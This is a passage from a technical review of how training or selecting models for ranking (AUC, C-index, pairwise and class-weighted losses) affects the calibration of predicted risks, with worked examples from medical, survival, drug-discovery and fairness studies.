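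In the example cohort, the balanced risks are 19.8%, 67.1% and 92.5%, the same as the logistic loss gave with its constant at zero. Their mean is 0.703 among cases and 0.297 among non-cases, so Δ = 0.406 and the multiplier is 1.42. The middle group therefore scores 0.67 above the low group, and the high group scores 0.36 above the middle group.

These scores are a linear function of the balanced risk w, not of the log-odds. The true log-odds rise by 3.1 per unit of score from the low to the middle group and by 5.0 from the middle to the high group, so no intercept and slope can convert the scores into the true risks. A developer would need a curved map that recovers w from the score and then multiplies the odds w/(1 − w) by π/(1 − π). The multiplier on w in the score also depends on the population, because Δ is larger where the features separate cases from non-cases more clearly. Menon and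 Williamson prove more generally that, for a broad class of smooth convex losses that do not satisfy the condition in Theorem 2, the best score is still an increasing function of the true risk, but the function changes with the population.

### Losses that fail even at ranking

So far each loss has produced the right order. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) studies when this is guaranteed. Gao and Zhou call a loss *consistent* with AUC if, in every population, models whose expected loss approaches its minimum also have an AUC that approaches its maximum. They prove that a convex loss can be consistent only if it is differentiable at d = 0 with a negative slope there. This condition is not sufficient, but a convex loss that meets it is consistent if it is also differentiable everywhere and never increases with d.

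The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet all these conditions. The squared loss does not, because it increases once d exceeds 1, but Gao and colleagues proved that it is consistent anyway. Yang and Ying call the full set of conditions necessary, which can't be right, since their own table lists the squared loss as consistent.

The hinge loss is not consistent. It is convex and has a negative slope at zero, but it has a corner at d = 1. Take three equally common groups with true risks of 40%, 50% and 70%. The hinge loss is lowest when their scores are 0, 0 and 1, which ties the first two groups.

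Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would rank the groups correctly, but their expected loss is 0.786, against 0.777 for the tied scores. Switching from the tied scores to these raises the scores of the upper two groups by one point. This cuts the loss from 1 to 0 for pairs with the case in the 50% group and the non-case in the 40% group, which make up 13.4% of all pairs. It adds 1 to the loss for pairs with the case in the 40% group and the non-case in either of the other two, which make up 14.3%. The tie therefore has the lower expected loss, but it reduces the AUC from 0.634 to 0.612. More data would not help, because the tied scores minimise the expected loss.

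Uematsu and Lee prove that ties like this are a general feature of the hinge loss. If the set of patterns is finite or countable and the best score is unique up to a constant, neighbouring patterns in the ranking have scores that differ by exactly 0 or 1. The groups in the example cohort are far enough apart to avoid ties, so they get scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the AUC is 0.837. But the two equal steps correspond to odds ratios of 8.3 and 6, so the scores contain no information about the size of either gap in odds.

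Gao and Zhou also show that the hinge loss is consistent if every patient's true risk is either 0 or 1, which is rarely realistic in medicine. Replacing the corner with a short curve makes it consistent in general. For the logistic loss, they prove that the AUC falls short of its maximum by at most 2√ε, where ε is the excess expected loss. An excess of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an AUC within 0.02 of the maximum.

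### The min-max form used for deep networks

The example cohort has 10,000 patients but 1.96 million pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patients. Neural networks also train on small batches, which may contain few cases or none. Ying, Wen and Lyu found a way to avoid forming pairs for the squared loss in 2016, as Yang and Ying describe.

Let c be the target gap between a case and a non-case, which was 1 in the formulas above. The quantity c − f(x) + f(x′) has a mean of c − D. The case and the non-case are independent draws, so its variance is V₁ + V₀, the variance of the scores among cases plus the variance among non-cases. The mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so

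average loss = V₁ + V₀ + (c − D)².

Each term can now become an average over single patients. V₁ is the smallest average of (f(x) − a₁)² among cases over all values of a number a₁, and V₀ is the same for non-cases with a number a₀. The last term is the largest value of 2λ(c − D) − λ² over all values of λ. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model, a₁ and a₀, and at the same time raises it by adjusting λ, hence the name "min-max". *Adaptive Algorithms with Sharp Convergence Rates for Stochastic Hierarchical Optimization* (Gong, Hao and Liu, 2025) still describes this kind of optimisation as the foundation of AUC maximisation.

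Adding a constant to every score leaves V₁, V₀ and D unchanged, so the exact loss still doesn't determine the intercept. But the intercept can move during training, because its expected gradient is proportional to (m₁ − a₁) + (m₀ − a₀), which is zero once a₁ and a₀ match the mean scores they track. Until then, the intercept drifts by an amount that depends on the starting values and step sizes, not on how many patients have the outcome.

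Yuan, Yan, Sonka and Yang argued in 2021 that the squared loss is sensitive to noisy data and has a harmful effect on easy examples. Their *AUC margin loss* replaces the last term with max(0, c − D)², which means that λ can't be negative in the min-max form. The loss still depends only on V₁, V₀ and D, so this change doesn't affect the level of predicted risk. It also doesn't change the best score if the model can shrink its scores. Whenever D is greater than c, shrinking all the scores until D equals c reduces both variances, so the best score has D ≤ c, where the two losses are identical. Any difference in their results must come from the course of training or from limits on the model.

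The intercept does matter if a sigmoid comes before the loss. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* uses this arrangement, following a recommendation for the AUC margin loss. The loss then compares numbers between 0 and 1, and a constant added inside the sigmoid no longer cancels. The outputs are still not true risks. With c = 1, the best scores for the example cohort would span 1.03, slightly more than the available range, so training pushes the low group towards 0% and the high group towards 100%, and the middle group ends up at 67%. The mean output is 15%. These outputs look like probabilities but are more extreme than those of the logistic loss.

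The experiments in that paper could not have revealed such errors. The researchers trained image classifiers on data with 10%, 1% or 0.1% positive examples and measured the AUC on test sets with 50%. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so this is a fair way to compare rankings, but even risks perfectly calibrated to the training population would have been far too low in the test sets.

### Class weighting and balanced sampling

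Many developers who face a rare outcome keep the log loss but give cases more weight, or draw training batches with equal numbers of cases and non-cases. This also removes the base rate. If cases and non-cases have equal total weight, a patient pattern x contributes

−g₁(x) ln p − g₀(x) ln(1 − p)

to the loss, up to a common factor, and the minimum is at p = g₁(x)/(g₁(x) + g₀(x)), the balanced risk. In the example cohort the model would predict 19.8%, 67.1% and 92.5%, exactly as the pairwise logistic loss does with its constant at zero. The min-max form contains the same weighting. In the version that Yang and Ying give, the squared term for each case has a weight of 1 − π and that for each non-case has a weight of π, or 0.98 and 0.02 in the example cohort.

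The balanced log loss offers a similar guarantee on ranking. In a balanced population, Narasimhan and Agarwal's bound limits the shortfall in AUC to four times the mean absolute error of the predicted risks. The excess log loss is at least twice the mean squared error, so the shortfall is at most 4√(ε/2), or about 2.8√ε, where ε is the excess balanced log loss. This is close to the 2√ε bound for the pairwise logistic loss, although neither bound shows which method ranks better on real data. In 2011, Kotlowski and colleagues studied how minimising a logistic or exponential loss on individual patients, rather than pairs, affects the AUC. Agarwal later extended their results to a broad class of proper losses, as Gao and Zhou recount.

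The two approaches differ in the constant. A pairwise loss leaves it undetermined, so a developer can't work out the right shift from the base rate alone and has to estimate it by comparing the model's scores with outcomes. Class weighting fixes the constant at the value for a population that is half cases. If the training data have the same base rate as the patients who will receive predictions, the correction follows from the weights: add ln(π/(1 − π)) to the log-odds, which is −3.89 in the example cohort. Equivalently, the corrected risk is

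πw / (πw + (1 − π)(1 − w)).

For the high group this is 0.02 × 0.925 / (0.02 × 0.925 + 0.98 × 0.075) = 20%. With other weights, the developer divides the predicted odds by the ratio of the weight on a case to the weight on a non-case. The correction is exact only if the model has learned the balanced risk accurately. It is easy to forget because the uncorrected outputs come from a proper loss and are well calibrated for the reweighted population, though not for the real one.

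## What happens to calibration when models are trained or chosen for ranking

A ranking objective doesn't determine the level of predicted risk. The size of the resulting errors depends on the data, the network and the training run, so it can be measured only by experiment. Some developers train on a ranking loss. Others train on log loss or another likelihood and use the AUC only to choose settings or to decide when to stop training. Many researchers do neither, but publish the AUC as the only evidence that their model works. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but readers can't tell whether the probabilities are right.

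### Deep AUC maximisation on medical images

In *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020) tested the AUC margin loss on four kinds of medical image. They targeted the AUC because it is the default measure in medical image classification and positive images are usually rare. In *Deep AUC Maximization for Medical Image Classification*, Yang (2021) summarised the gains over networks trained with cross-entropy (log loss).

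| Images | Training images | Positive | Improvement over log loss | Competition rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 20% | 2% | 1st of more than 150 |
| Skin lesions | 46,131 | 7% | 1% | 33rd of 3,314 |
| Mammograms | 55,000 | 13% | 1.5% | none |
| Tumour tissue | 148,960 | 1% | 5% | none |

These four results are good evidence that a ranking loss can improve ranking, but they don't show how far off the probabilities are, because Yang gives no calibration measure for any of them. Yang also doesn't list calibration among the open problems.

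The training procedure could cause calibration errors. Developers first train the whole network with log loss, then use the AUC loss to fine-tune the image-processing layers and learn the final classifier. The final classifier contains the intercept, so the level of risk that the network learned from the log loss may be lost in the second stage. A developer who follows this procedure could easily test for this by comparing the calibration of the two networks, since they already have both.

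### A pure ranking loss in survival analysis

Survival analysis predicts when an event will happen. Researchers call patients *censored* if they leave a study or reach its end without having the event. The counterpart of the AUC is the *concordance index*, or C-index. The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient who had the event first has the higher predicted risk, counting only pairs for which the data show who that was. Researchers judge the predicted probabilities with the *integrated Brier score*, which is the Brier score averaged over the follow-up period, with weights that correct for censoring. Lower is better, and the score depends on both ranking and calibration.

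The strongest evidence that a ranking loss need not spoil the probabilities comes from this field. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, used the loss

ℓ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(d/τ)),

where d is the score of the patient with the earlier event minus the score of the other patient, and τ = 0.1. The loss is close to 1 for a pair in the wrong order and close to 0 for a pair in the right order, so its average is close to one minus the C-index. They trained the same networks with this loss and with several others on 18 datasets, using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives integrated Brier scores for the ranking loss, the Cox loss (the standard loss in survival analysis) and multi-task logistic regression, which models the probability of an event in each time interval.

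| Data | Ranking loss | Cox loss | Multi-task logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tabular datasets | 0.131 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Four pathology datasets | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.146 |
| Head and neck cancer, CT and PET | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Colorectal liver metastases, CT | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Glioma, MRI | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| Glioblastoma, MRI | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The ranking loss is nearly level with the Cox loss everywhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that a pure ranking loss does not sacrifice calibration once they combine its scores with a baseline. The baseline is essential, because it supplies the level of risk. They used the Breslow method, in which the predicted risk of an event by time t is

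1 − exp(−H₀(t) exp(f)),

where f is the patient's score and H₀(t) is the baseline, the same for everyone. To estimate H₀(t), take each event up to time t, divide 1 by the sum of exp(f) over all patients still under observation at that moment, and add up the results. If a developer adds 5 to every score, each exp(f) grows by a factor of e⁵ and H₀(t) shrinks by the same factor, so the predicted risks don't change. The constant that the ranking loss leaves undetermined no longer matters, and the number of observed events sets the level.

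In the example cohort, estimating the baseline brings the predicted risks close to the true ones. With the three log likelihood ratios, −1.40, 0.71 and 2.51, as the scores f, the sum of exp(f) over the 10,000 patients is 11,157. If, for simplicity, all 200 events happen at the same moment, the baseline is 200/11,157 = 0.018. The predicted risks are then 0.4%, 3.6% and 19.7%, compared with true risks of 0.5%, 4% and 20%. The logistic function alone gave 19.8%, 67.1% and 92.5% for the same scores.

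The Cox loss also leaves the overall level of risk undetermined. For each event, it uses the ratio of exp(f) for the patient who had the event to the sum of exp(f) over everyone still at risk, so adding a constant to f doesn't change the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore compared two losses that leave the level undetermined, and they set the level the same way for both. Multi-task logistic regression, which needs no separate baseline, did clearly better on the tabular data but not on the images.

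A baseline can't correct the spread of the scores, because it multiplies everyone's hazard (the rate at which events occur) by the same factor. If the scores in the example cohort were twice as far apart, the Breslow method would give risks of 0.01%, 1.0% and 30.7%. The predicted total of 170 cases would still be close to the actual 200, but the predicted risk would be too high for the high group and too low for the other two.

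Chen and colleagues' loss does not prevent this. Take two feature patterns, and let d be the score at the pattern with the higher true risk minus the score at the other. Let A be the probability that a random pair has the case at the higher-risk pattern and the non-case at the other, and B the probability of the reverse, so that A > B. Since ℓ(−d) = 1 − ℓ(d), these pairs together contribute B + (A − B)ℓ(d) to the loss, which keeps falling as d grows. The best gap is therefore infinite, and the spread of the trained scores depends on the temperature τ, the network and the length of training. The results suggest that in these 18 datasets the spread was about as good as under the Cox loss. However, Chen and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best C-index on validation data, which might have left the Cox models with a worse spread than they could have had.

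### More weight on ranking, worse probabilities

DeepHit, a neural survival model from 2018, has a loss that mixes a likelihood with a ranking term. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, weighted the likelihood by α and the ranking term by 1 − α, and trained four kinds of network with this loss. For each network and dataset, they ran a random search over 150 settings, including α, once to find the best integrated Brier score on validation data and once to find the best C-index.

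Across 74 combinations of dataset and network, searching for the best C-index improved the C-index by a median of 0.0018 and worsened the integrated Brier score by a median of 0.0117. The C-index improved in 45 combinations, and the Brier score worsened in 57. For comparison, the gap between Chen and colleagues' ranking loss and multi-task logistic regression on tabular data is 0.011.

The pattern held for all four networks. The table gives the median weight on the ranking term under each search and the median changes from searching for the best C-index instead of the best Brier score.

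| Network | Ranking weight, Brier search | Ranking weight, C-index search | Change in Brier score | Change in C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain three-layer network | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.0069 | +0.0018 |
| SurvTRACE | 0.34 | 0.71 | +0.0082 | +0.0006 |
| TabM | 0.42 | 0.80 | +0.0142 | +0.0020 |
| RealMLP | 0.34 | 1.00 | +0.0150 | +0.0018 |

The Brier score worsened more for networks whose search put more weight on ranking, and most for RealMLP, whose search gave the likelihood almost no weight. This is what the theory predicts, but four networks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways.

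Since the C-index didn't fall, most of the damage was probably to the probabilities and not the ranking, though Alberge and colleagues did not split the Brier score to check. Their two direct measures of calibration gave different results. The first compares the average predicted risk with the observed incidence over time, and the models trained with a ranking term had the largest errors. The second, *D-calibration*, checks whether patients' predicted survival probabilities at the time of their events are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be if the predictions are right. On D-calibration, the results for the different losses overlapped heavily. Alberge and colleagues draw no conclusion from either measure.

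### Tuning networks on AUC

A developer who never uses a ranking loss can still choose a model for its ranking. Friesacher, Mervin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Well-Informed Decision-Making in Drug Discovery*, studied this choice directly. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a chemical compound acts on a given protein, using data on three proteins:

- CYP3A4, with 7,619 results, 25% of them active
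- MAO-A, with 2,917 results, 26% active
- hERG, with 9,558 results, 8% active

They grouped similar compounds together before splitting the data, so the test compounds differed chemically from the training compounds. They then tried every combination in a grid of network sizes, dropout rates, learning rates and weight penalties, and picked the best on a validation set by one of four criteria. The table shows expected calibration errors, averaged over ten repeats.

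| Criterion for tuning | Error, CYP3A4 | Error, MAO-A | Error, hERG | AUC, CYP3A4 | AUC, MAO-A | AUC, hERG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.149 | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.780 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| AUC | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.695 | 0.761 |
| Log loss | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.029 | 0.798 | 0.722 | 0.806 |
| Calibration error | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.774 |

For all three proteins, tuning on AUC gave a calibration error 1.4 to 2.6 times as large as tuning on log loss. It also gave a lower AUC on the test compounds, which surprised Friesacher and colleagues. They suggest that tuning on log loss or calibration error favours settings that overfit less.

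The AUC-tuned networks also did badly on the Brier score, with 0.195 for CYP3A4, 0.252 for MAO-A and 0.079 for hERG. A model that gave every compound the overall share of actives would score about 0.189, 0.192 and 0.073, assuming the test compounds had the same share of actives as the whole dataset. By this measure, the networks' probabilities were worse than using one number for every compound, even though the networks ranked compounds well above chance.

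Friesacher and colleagues then applied *Platt scaling*, which fits a slope and an intercept to the network's log-odds on held-out data. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to this step.

| Protein | Calibration error, AUC-tuned, before | Calibration error, AUC-tuned, after | Brier score, AUC-tuned, after | Brier score, log-loss-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | 0.180 | 0.042 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
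| MAO-A | 0.238 | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| hERG | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.055 |

The scaling removed most of the calibration error without changing the AUC, so most of the error lay in the level and spread of the predictions. But even after the same scaling, the AUC-tuned networks had worse Brier scores than the log-loss-tuned networks, because they also ranked the test compounds less well.

*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) makes a common recommendation, which is to choose the model that ranks best and then improve its calibration with a method that keeps the ranking. It cites several earlier studies in which adding a calibration term to the training loss made ranking worse, sometimes much worse. A proper loss is a better guide than a calibration term, which a constant prediction can satisfy. In Friesacher and colleagues' experiment, choosing models by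 log loss gave better ranking and calibration than choosing by AUC on all three proteins, so choosing by AUC would have worsened the ranking in a way that later recalibration could not fix. The experiment covers three small datasets and one simple kind of network, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

### Stopping training at the best ranking

Developers also use a ranking measure to choose among the versions of a network that training produces, one after each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues' training curves suggest how this can harm calibration. For the Cox loss and several others, the validation loss started to rise while the C-index stayed flat. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to ordinary overfitting, in which the network keeps making its scores more extreme without changing their order. A developer who watches only the C-index has no reason to prefer a version from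 before the rise, although later versions have worse probabilities.

The C-index, like the AUC, stays the same when a developer multiplies every score by a positive number k, so it can't be used to choose k. But Chen and colleagues prove that the Cox loss is a strictly convex function of k, so at most one value of k minimizes it.

Choosing the version of a model with the lowest validation loss, rather than the highest validation C-index, can worsen its ranking. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting drop in test C-index. The average drop was small for the likelihood and margin losses, but it reached 0.08 for DeepHit and 0.11 for a method called TripleSurv on their worst datasets. The drop never exceeded 0.011 for Chen and colleagues' own ranking loss.

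### Are networks trained on log loss calibrated to begin with?

Choosing models by log loss did not guarantee good probabilities either. Friesacher and colleagues' networks tuned by log loss had calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.17, and Platt scaling reduced the error for all three proteins, to between 0.01 and 0.05. On MAO-A, the smallest dataset, the network tuned by log loss had a Brier score of 0.212 before scaling, worse than the 0.192 of a constant prediction.

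Log loss is proper, but a network flexible enough to tell apart every patient in a finite training set can get a lower loss than the true risks would give, by predicting 100% for each patient who had the outcome and 0% for each who didn't. Training therefore tends to push predictions towards the extremes unless something stops it. As Friesacher and colleagues recount, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large neural networks were poorly calibrated despite high accuracy, and linked this to overfitting. Other researchers found that networks grow more overconfident as new data move further from the training data, and Friesacher and colleagues built that kind of shift into their test.

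Overfitting can miscalibrate models trained with log loss as well as those trained for ranking, mostly by distorting the spread of their predictions. But log loss still corrects the average risk through the intercept, which a pairwise loss does not.

### Class weights in clinical models

In *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek (2023) trained four kinds of neural network with class weights on Dutch general-practice records. The networks predicted three outcomes: death within 30 days of a visit in patients over 60, readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, and dementia within five years. The weight on each case was the number of non-cases divided by the number of cases.

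The networks overestimated risk, and Fridgeirsson and colleagues had to recalibrate them. They don't report how large the error was before recalibration, but in theory a network that exactly minimises the class-weighted loss predicts odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the weight.

| Outcome | Patients or visits | Share with outcome | Weight on a case | Prediction for a true risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
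| Death | 3,836,184 | 1.0% | 103 | 84% |
| Readmission | 206,995 | 9.8% | 9.2 | 33% |
| Dementia | 287,208 | 1.6% | 60 | 76% |

A patient whose true risk equals the base rate would get a prediction of 50% in all three problems. It would be a serious mistake for a doctor to tell a patient with a 5% risk of dementia that the risk is 76%.

Fridgeirsson and colleagues recalibrated every model, including the two baselines (a penalised logistic regression and a model built from decision trees), by fitting a slope and an intercept on validation data, as in Platt scaling. Afterwards most models were well calibrated for most of their predictions, but one network underestimated the risk of dementia, and several models, including the logistic regression, overestimated the risk of readmission for high-risk patients. For death, only two of the six models were well calibrated. A single slope and intercept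 can undo the effect of the class weights, but they can't correct every nonlinear error in calibration.

The networks had little or no advantage in ranking over the simpler baselines. For death, the best network had an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.938 for the decision trees. For dementia, logistic regression had the highest AUC. Fridgeirsson and colleagues did not train the networks without weights, so we can't tell from their study whether the weights helped ranking.

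### Publishing a ranking measure alone

Readers can't find errors like these in a paper that reports only a C-index or an AUC. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not match their stated aims. In one example, developers wanted a neural network to predict survival probabilities for each patient with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, but they evaluated it only with the C-index. The 72% is not a count of miscalibrated models. Lillelund and colleagues also marked papers down for failing to state or correct for their assumptions about censoring.

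To check calibration, da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, rebuilt models from three papers outside medicine that had reported a C-index but no calibration measure. The models predicted hard-drive failure, default on peer-to-peer loans, and when users stop taking part in online communities. All seven models they fitted failed a statistical test of D-calibration.

The hard-drive model is the most striking because it ranks so well, with a C-index of 0.96, yet the test rejected its calibration with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. The p-value is that small mostly because the dataset has about 18,000 drives, enough to detect even small errors, so the errors themselves are easier to interpret.

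| Time | Mean predicted risk of failure | Observed failures | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% | 4.3% | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.3 |
| 36 months | 12.4% | 14.6% | 2.1 |

The model missed about a quarter of the failures in the first year and about a seventh by the third. This is a moderate error, far smaller than the sixfold or greater overestimates that class weights can produce. Da Silva and Alvares measured it on the drives they used to fit the model, because a version fitted on the training data alone did not converge. Errors on new drives could well be larger.

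A separate problem is that the original researchers included every drive that failed but only healthy drives more than seven years old. Failures are therefore more common in their data than among drives in general, much as in a case-control study, so even a model perfectly calibrated on their data would overestimate the risk for an ordinary drive.

Da Silva and Alvares also tested whether the C-index and the integrated Brier score would favour different models. The same model came first on both measures for the hard drives and for the online communities. For the loans, a linear Cox model had the better C-index (0.656 against 0.650) and a boosted one the better Brier score (0.481 against 0.547). This is weak evidence of a conflict, because there were only two models to compare and the boosted model had the better C-index in the original paper (0.674 against 0.659). The reversal appeared only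 because the refitted boosted model fell short of the published one. It is more worrying that both Brier scores are far above 0.25, which is roughly what a constant forecast of 50% would get.

Alberge and colleagues benchmarked 12 combinations of loss and network on 20 tabular datasets, ranking the combinations on each dataset by C-index and again by integrated Brier score. The median correlation between the two rankings was −0.23 on the datasets with several competing outcomes and −0.06 on those with a single outcome. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few datasets of each kind, but they give no sign that the model with the best published C-index would also produce good probabilities.

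## How calibration is lost within subgroups

A model can predict the right number of cases in the whole population while overestimating risk for one group of patients and underestimating it for another. Log loss limits this error, because a logistic regression with an indicator for a group must predict the right number of cases for that group in the training data. A pairwise loss imposes a weaker condition, only on how the group ranks against everyone else. Calibration within groups can survive pairwise training, depending on which pairs the developer uses, how flexible the model is and how long training runs.

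### The group equation in logistic regression

Logistic regression finds the weights at which the derivative of the log loss is zero for every feature. For feature j this means

Σ xⱼ (p − Y) = 0,

where the sum runs over the training data and p − Y is the predicted risk minus the outcome. If the feature is an indicator, equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, only the group's members contribute to the sum. The predicted risks in the group must then add up to the number of cases in it. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives this equation and notes that it holds for every category when a developer codes a categorical feature as a set of indicators.

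The result depends on the logistic function. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves the whole-population version, which uses a constant feature instead of the subgroup indicator, for regressions with the canonical link. For a yes-or-no outcome, this link is the log-odds. Regressions with other links, such as probit regression, generally don't have the property.

The equation is guaranteed to hold only on the training data, and a penalty on the group's weight breaks it. It ensures mean calibration within the group, but the spread of the predicted risks can still be wrong. It also applies only to groups that have their own indicator. A model with one indicator for women and another for patients over 75 predicts the right total for each group, but its total for women over 75 may be wrong.

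### The pairwise version

Let z be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let γ be its weight in the score. The score difference d between a case and a non-case contains γ times the difference in their values of z. That difference is 1 if only the case belongs to the group, −1 if only the non-case does, and 0 if both do or neither does. Setting the derivative of the pairwise logistic loss with respect to γ to zero gives

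Σ σ(−d) over pairs with only the case in the group = Σ σ(−d) over pairs with only the non-case in the group,

where σ is the logistic function. The term σ(−d) is close to 1 for a pair in the wrong order and close to 0 for a pair that is clearly in the right order, so each side is a smoothed count of misrankings. At the best γ, the group's cases lose to outside non-cases as often as outside cases lose to the group's non-cases. The equation leaves out pairs from within the group, and it doesn't involve the number of cases that the model predicts there.

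In an example with two groups of 10,000 patients, group A has a base rate of 2%, group B has a base rate of 6%, and the model's only feature is an indicator for B. Pairing each B case with each A non-case gives 600 × 9,800 = 5,880,000 pairs, and pairing each A case with each B non-case gives 200 × 9,400 = 1,880,000 pairs. The equation becomes 5,880,000 σ(−γ) = 1,880,000 σ(γ), so e^γ = 3.13, which is exactly the odds ratio between the two groups. The model therefore places the groups correctly relative to each other, but predicted risks of 24% and 50% satisfy the equation as well as the true risks of 2% and 6% do.

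### Within-group and cross-group AUC

The overall AUC mixes comparisons within groups and between them. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the *cross-group AUC* as the probability that a random case from group a scores above a random non-case from group b. They prove that

AUC = Σₐ Σ_b P(a | case) × P(b | non-case) × AUC(a, b),

where AUC(a, a) is the ordinary AUC within group a. Each part has a weight equal to its share of all pairs.

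If a group makes up 5% of patients and has the same base rate as the rest, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the pairs of a case and a non-case fall within the group. Another 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% pair a member with an outsider. If the AUC within the group fell from 0.84 to 0.5, which is no better than chance, that by itself would lower the overall AUC by less than 0.001. With a base rate of 6% in the group and 2% elsewhere, the shares rise to 0.7% and 17% because the group supplies more of the cases. Log loss gives the group 5% of the weight whatever its base rate.

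Errors in the group's level of risk have little net effect on the cross-group pairs. Suppose 5% of the example cohort belongs to a group with the same mix of true risks as everyone else, and a model doubles the odds for that group only. Its members' predicted risks become 1.0%, 7.7% and 33.3% instead of 0.5%, 4% and 20%. The model predicts 18 cases among these 500 patients, but only 10 occur. The AUC is still 0.837, both within the group and overall. A case from the group now scores above a non-case from outside it with probability 0.950, but a case from outside scores above a non-case from the group with probability only 0.723, and the two changes cancel.

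They cancel exactly because doubling the odds only breaks ties between patients with the same true risk, which doesn't change the AUC on average. If the risks were more finely spread, the AUC would fall, but only slightly, since most of the pairs that changed order would have similar true risks. The log loss also changes little, rising from 0.0754 to 0.0757. Its derivative with respect to the group's weight is much more informative, because it depends on the gap between the 18 predicted cases and the 10 observed ones.

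Cross-group AUCs can therefore reveal a shift that the other AUCs miss, but a gap between them does not always mean that a group is miscalibrated. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression and RankBoost, the ranking method that uses the exponential loss, on several datasets, and applied Platt scaling to RankBoost's scores. The table shows two of the datasets. COMPAS contains records on 6,167 criminal defendants, and a "case" is a person who did not reoffend. Framingham is a heart study of 4,658 people, and a case is a person who developed coronary heart disease within ten years.

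| Data and model | Groups | AUC within first | AUC within second | First-group case, second-group non-case | Second-group case, first-group non-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic | Black, white | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| COMPAS, RankBoost | Black, white | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.599 | 0.827 |
| Framingham, logistic | Men, women | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
| Framingham, RankBoost | Men, women | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.822 | 0.761 |

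The COMPAS gap is large, yet Kallus and Zhou report that the logistic regression was well calibrated for both groups. When base rates differ, calibrated scores are higher on average in the group with the higher base rate, so its cases outrank the other group's non-cases more often. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) shows this with a model that gives every member of a group that group's average rate. In the two-group example, everyone in A would get 2% and everyone in B 6%. These scores are calibrated in both groups, but the cross-group AUC is 1 for B's cases against A's non-cases and 0 for A's cases against B's non-cases.

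The results for RankBoost are similar to those for logistic regression, so choosing a ranking objective did not noticeably widen the gaps. The results do not show what happened to calibration, because the Brier scores Kallus and Zhou report for each group depend on both calibration and ranking.

Some developers now try to remove AUC gaps between groups. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains under a constraint that keeps every within-group and cross-group AUC close to the overall AUC, and *FairPOT* (2025) measures fairness by the difference between cross-group AUCs. If base rates differ between groups, predictions equal to the true risks will usually fail such a test, so a model must depart from those risks to pass.

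Kallus and Zhou adjusted one COMPAS group's scores for comparison, passing them through a new logistic curve that made the two cross-group AUCs nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.716. The overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The curve raises an original score of 50% to 59% in that group, while the other group's scores stay the same. If both groups' scores were calibrated before the change, the adjusted group's scores no longer are.

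Fairness penalties that don't involve the AUC can have a similar effect. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalised differences between groups in models built from three medical databases, the largest with about 8 million patients. The penalties made the models less accurate and introduced differences in calibration between groups.

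### Group calibration as a by-product of ordinary training

The group equation applies to models with an explicit group indicator. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a more general result for any score, however the developer obtained it. If the score's expected loss, measured by the Brier score or log loss, is close to that of the true risk given both the features and the group, the score must be nearly calibrated within each group.

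For the Brier score, the excess loss is the average squared difference between the model's score and the benchmark risk. A group with a share q of the patients contributes at most all of this excess, so the average squared difference within the group is at most the excess divided by q. The group's average calibration gap is at most the square root of that, because an average absolute value never exceeds the root of the average square. Liu and colleagues give a bound twice as large, which also covers the difference between the outcome rate at a given score in the group and the rate at that score in the whole population.

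In the example where a model doubles the odds for 5% of patients, the excess Brier score is 0.000056. Dividing by 0.05 and taking the square root gives a maximum calibration gap of 0.033 for that group, and the actual gap is 0.016. The same excess score allows a larger gap in a smaller group, and a high AUC does not limit the gap.

Liu and colleagues tested the result with logistic regressions on two datasets, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (48,842 people) and whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, reoffends within two years (7,214 people). On the income data, they plotted the observed rate in each tenth of the scores separately by sex and by race. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth, even when the model left out sex and race. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of good calibration, because they also appear when a group has too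 few people to show a difference. The gap between groups shrank with more training data and grew with fewer features or a heavier penalty on the weights.

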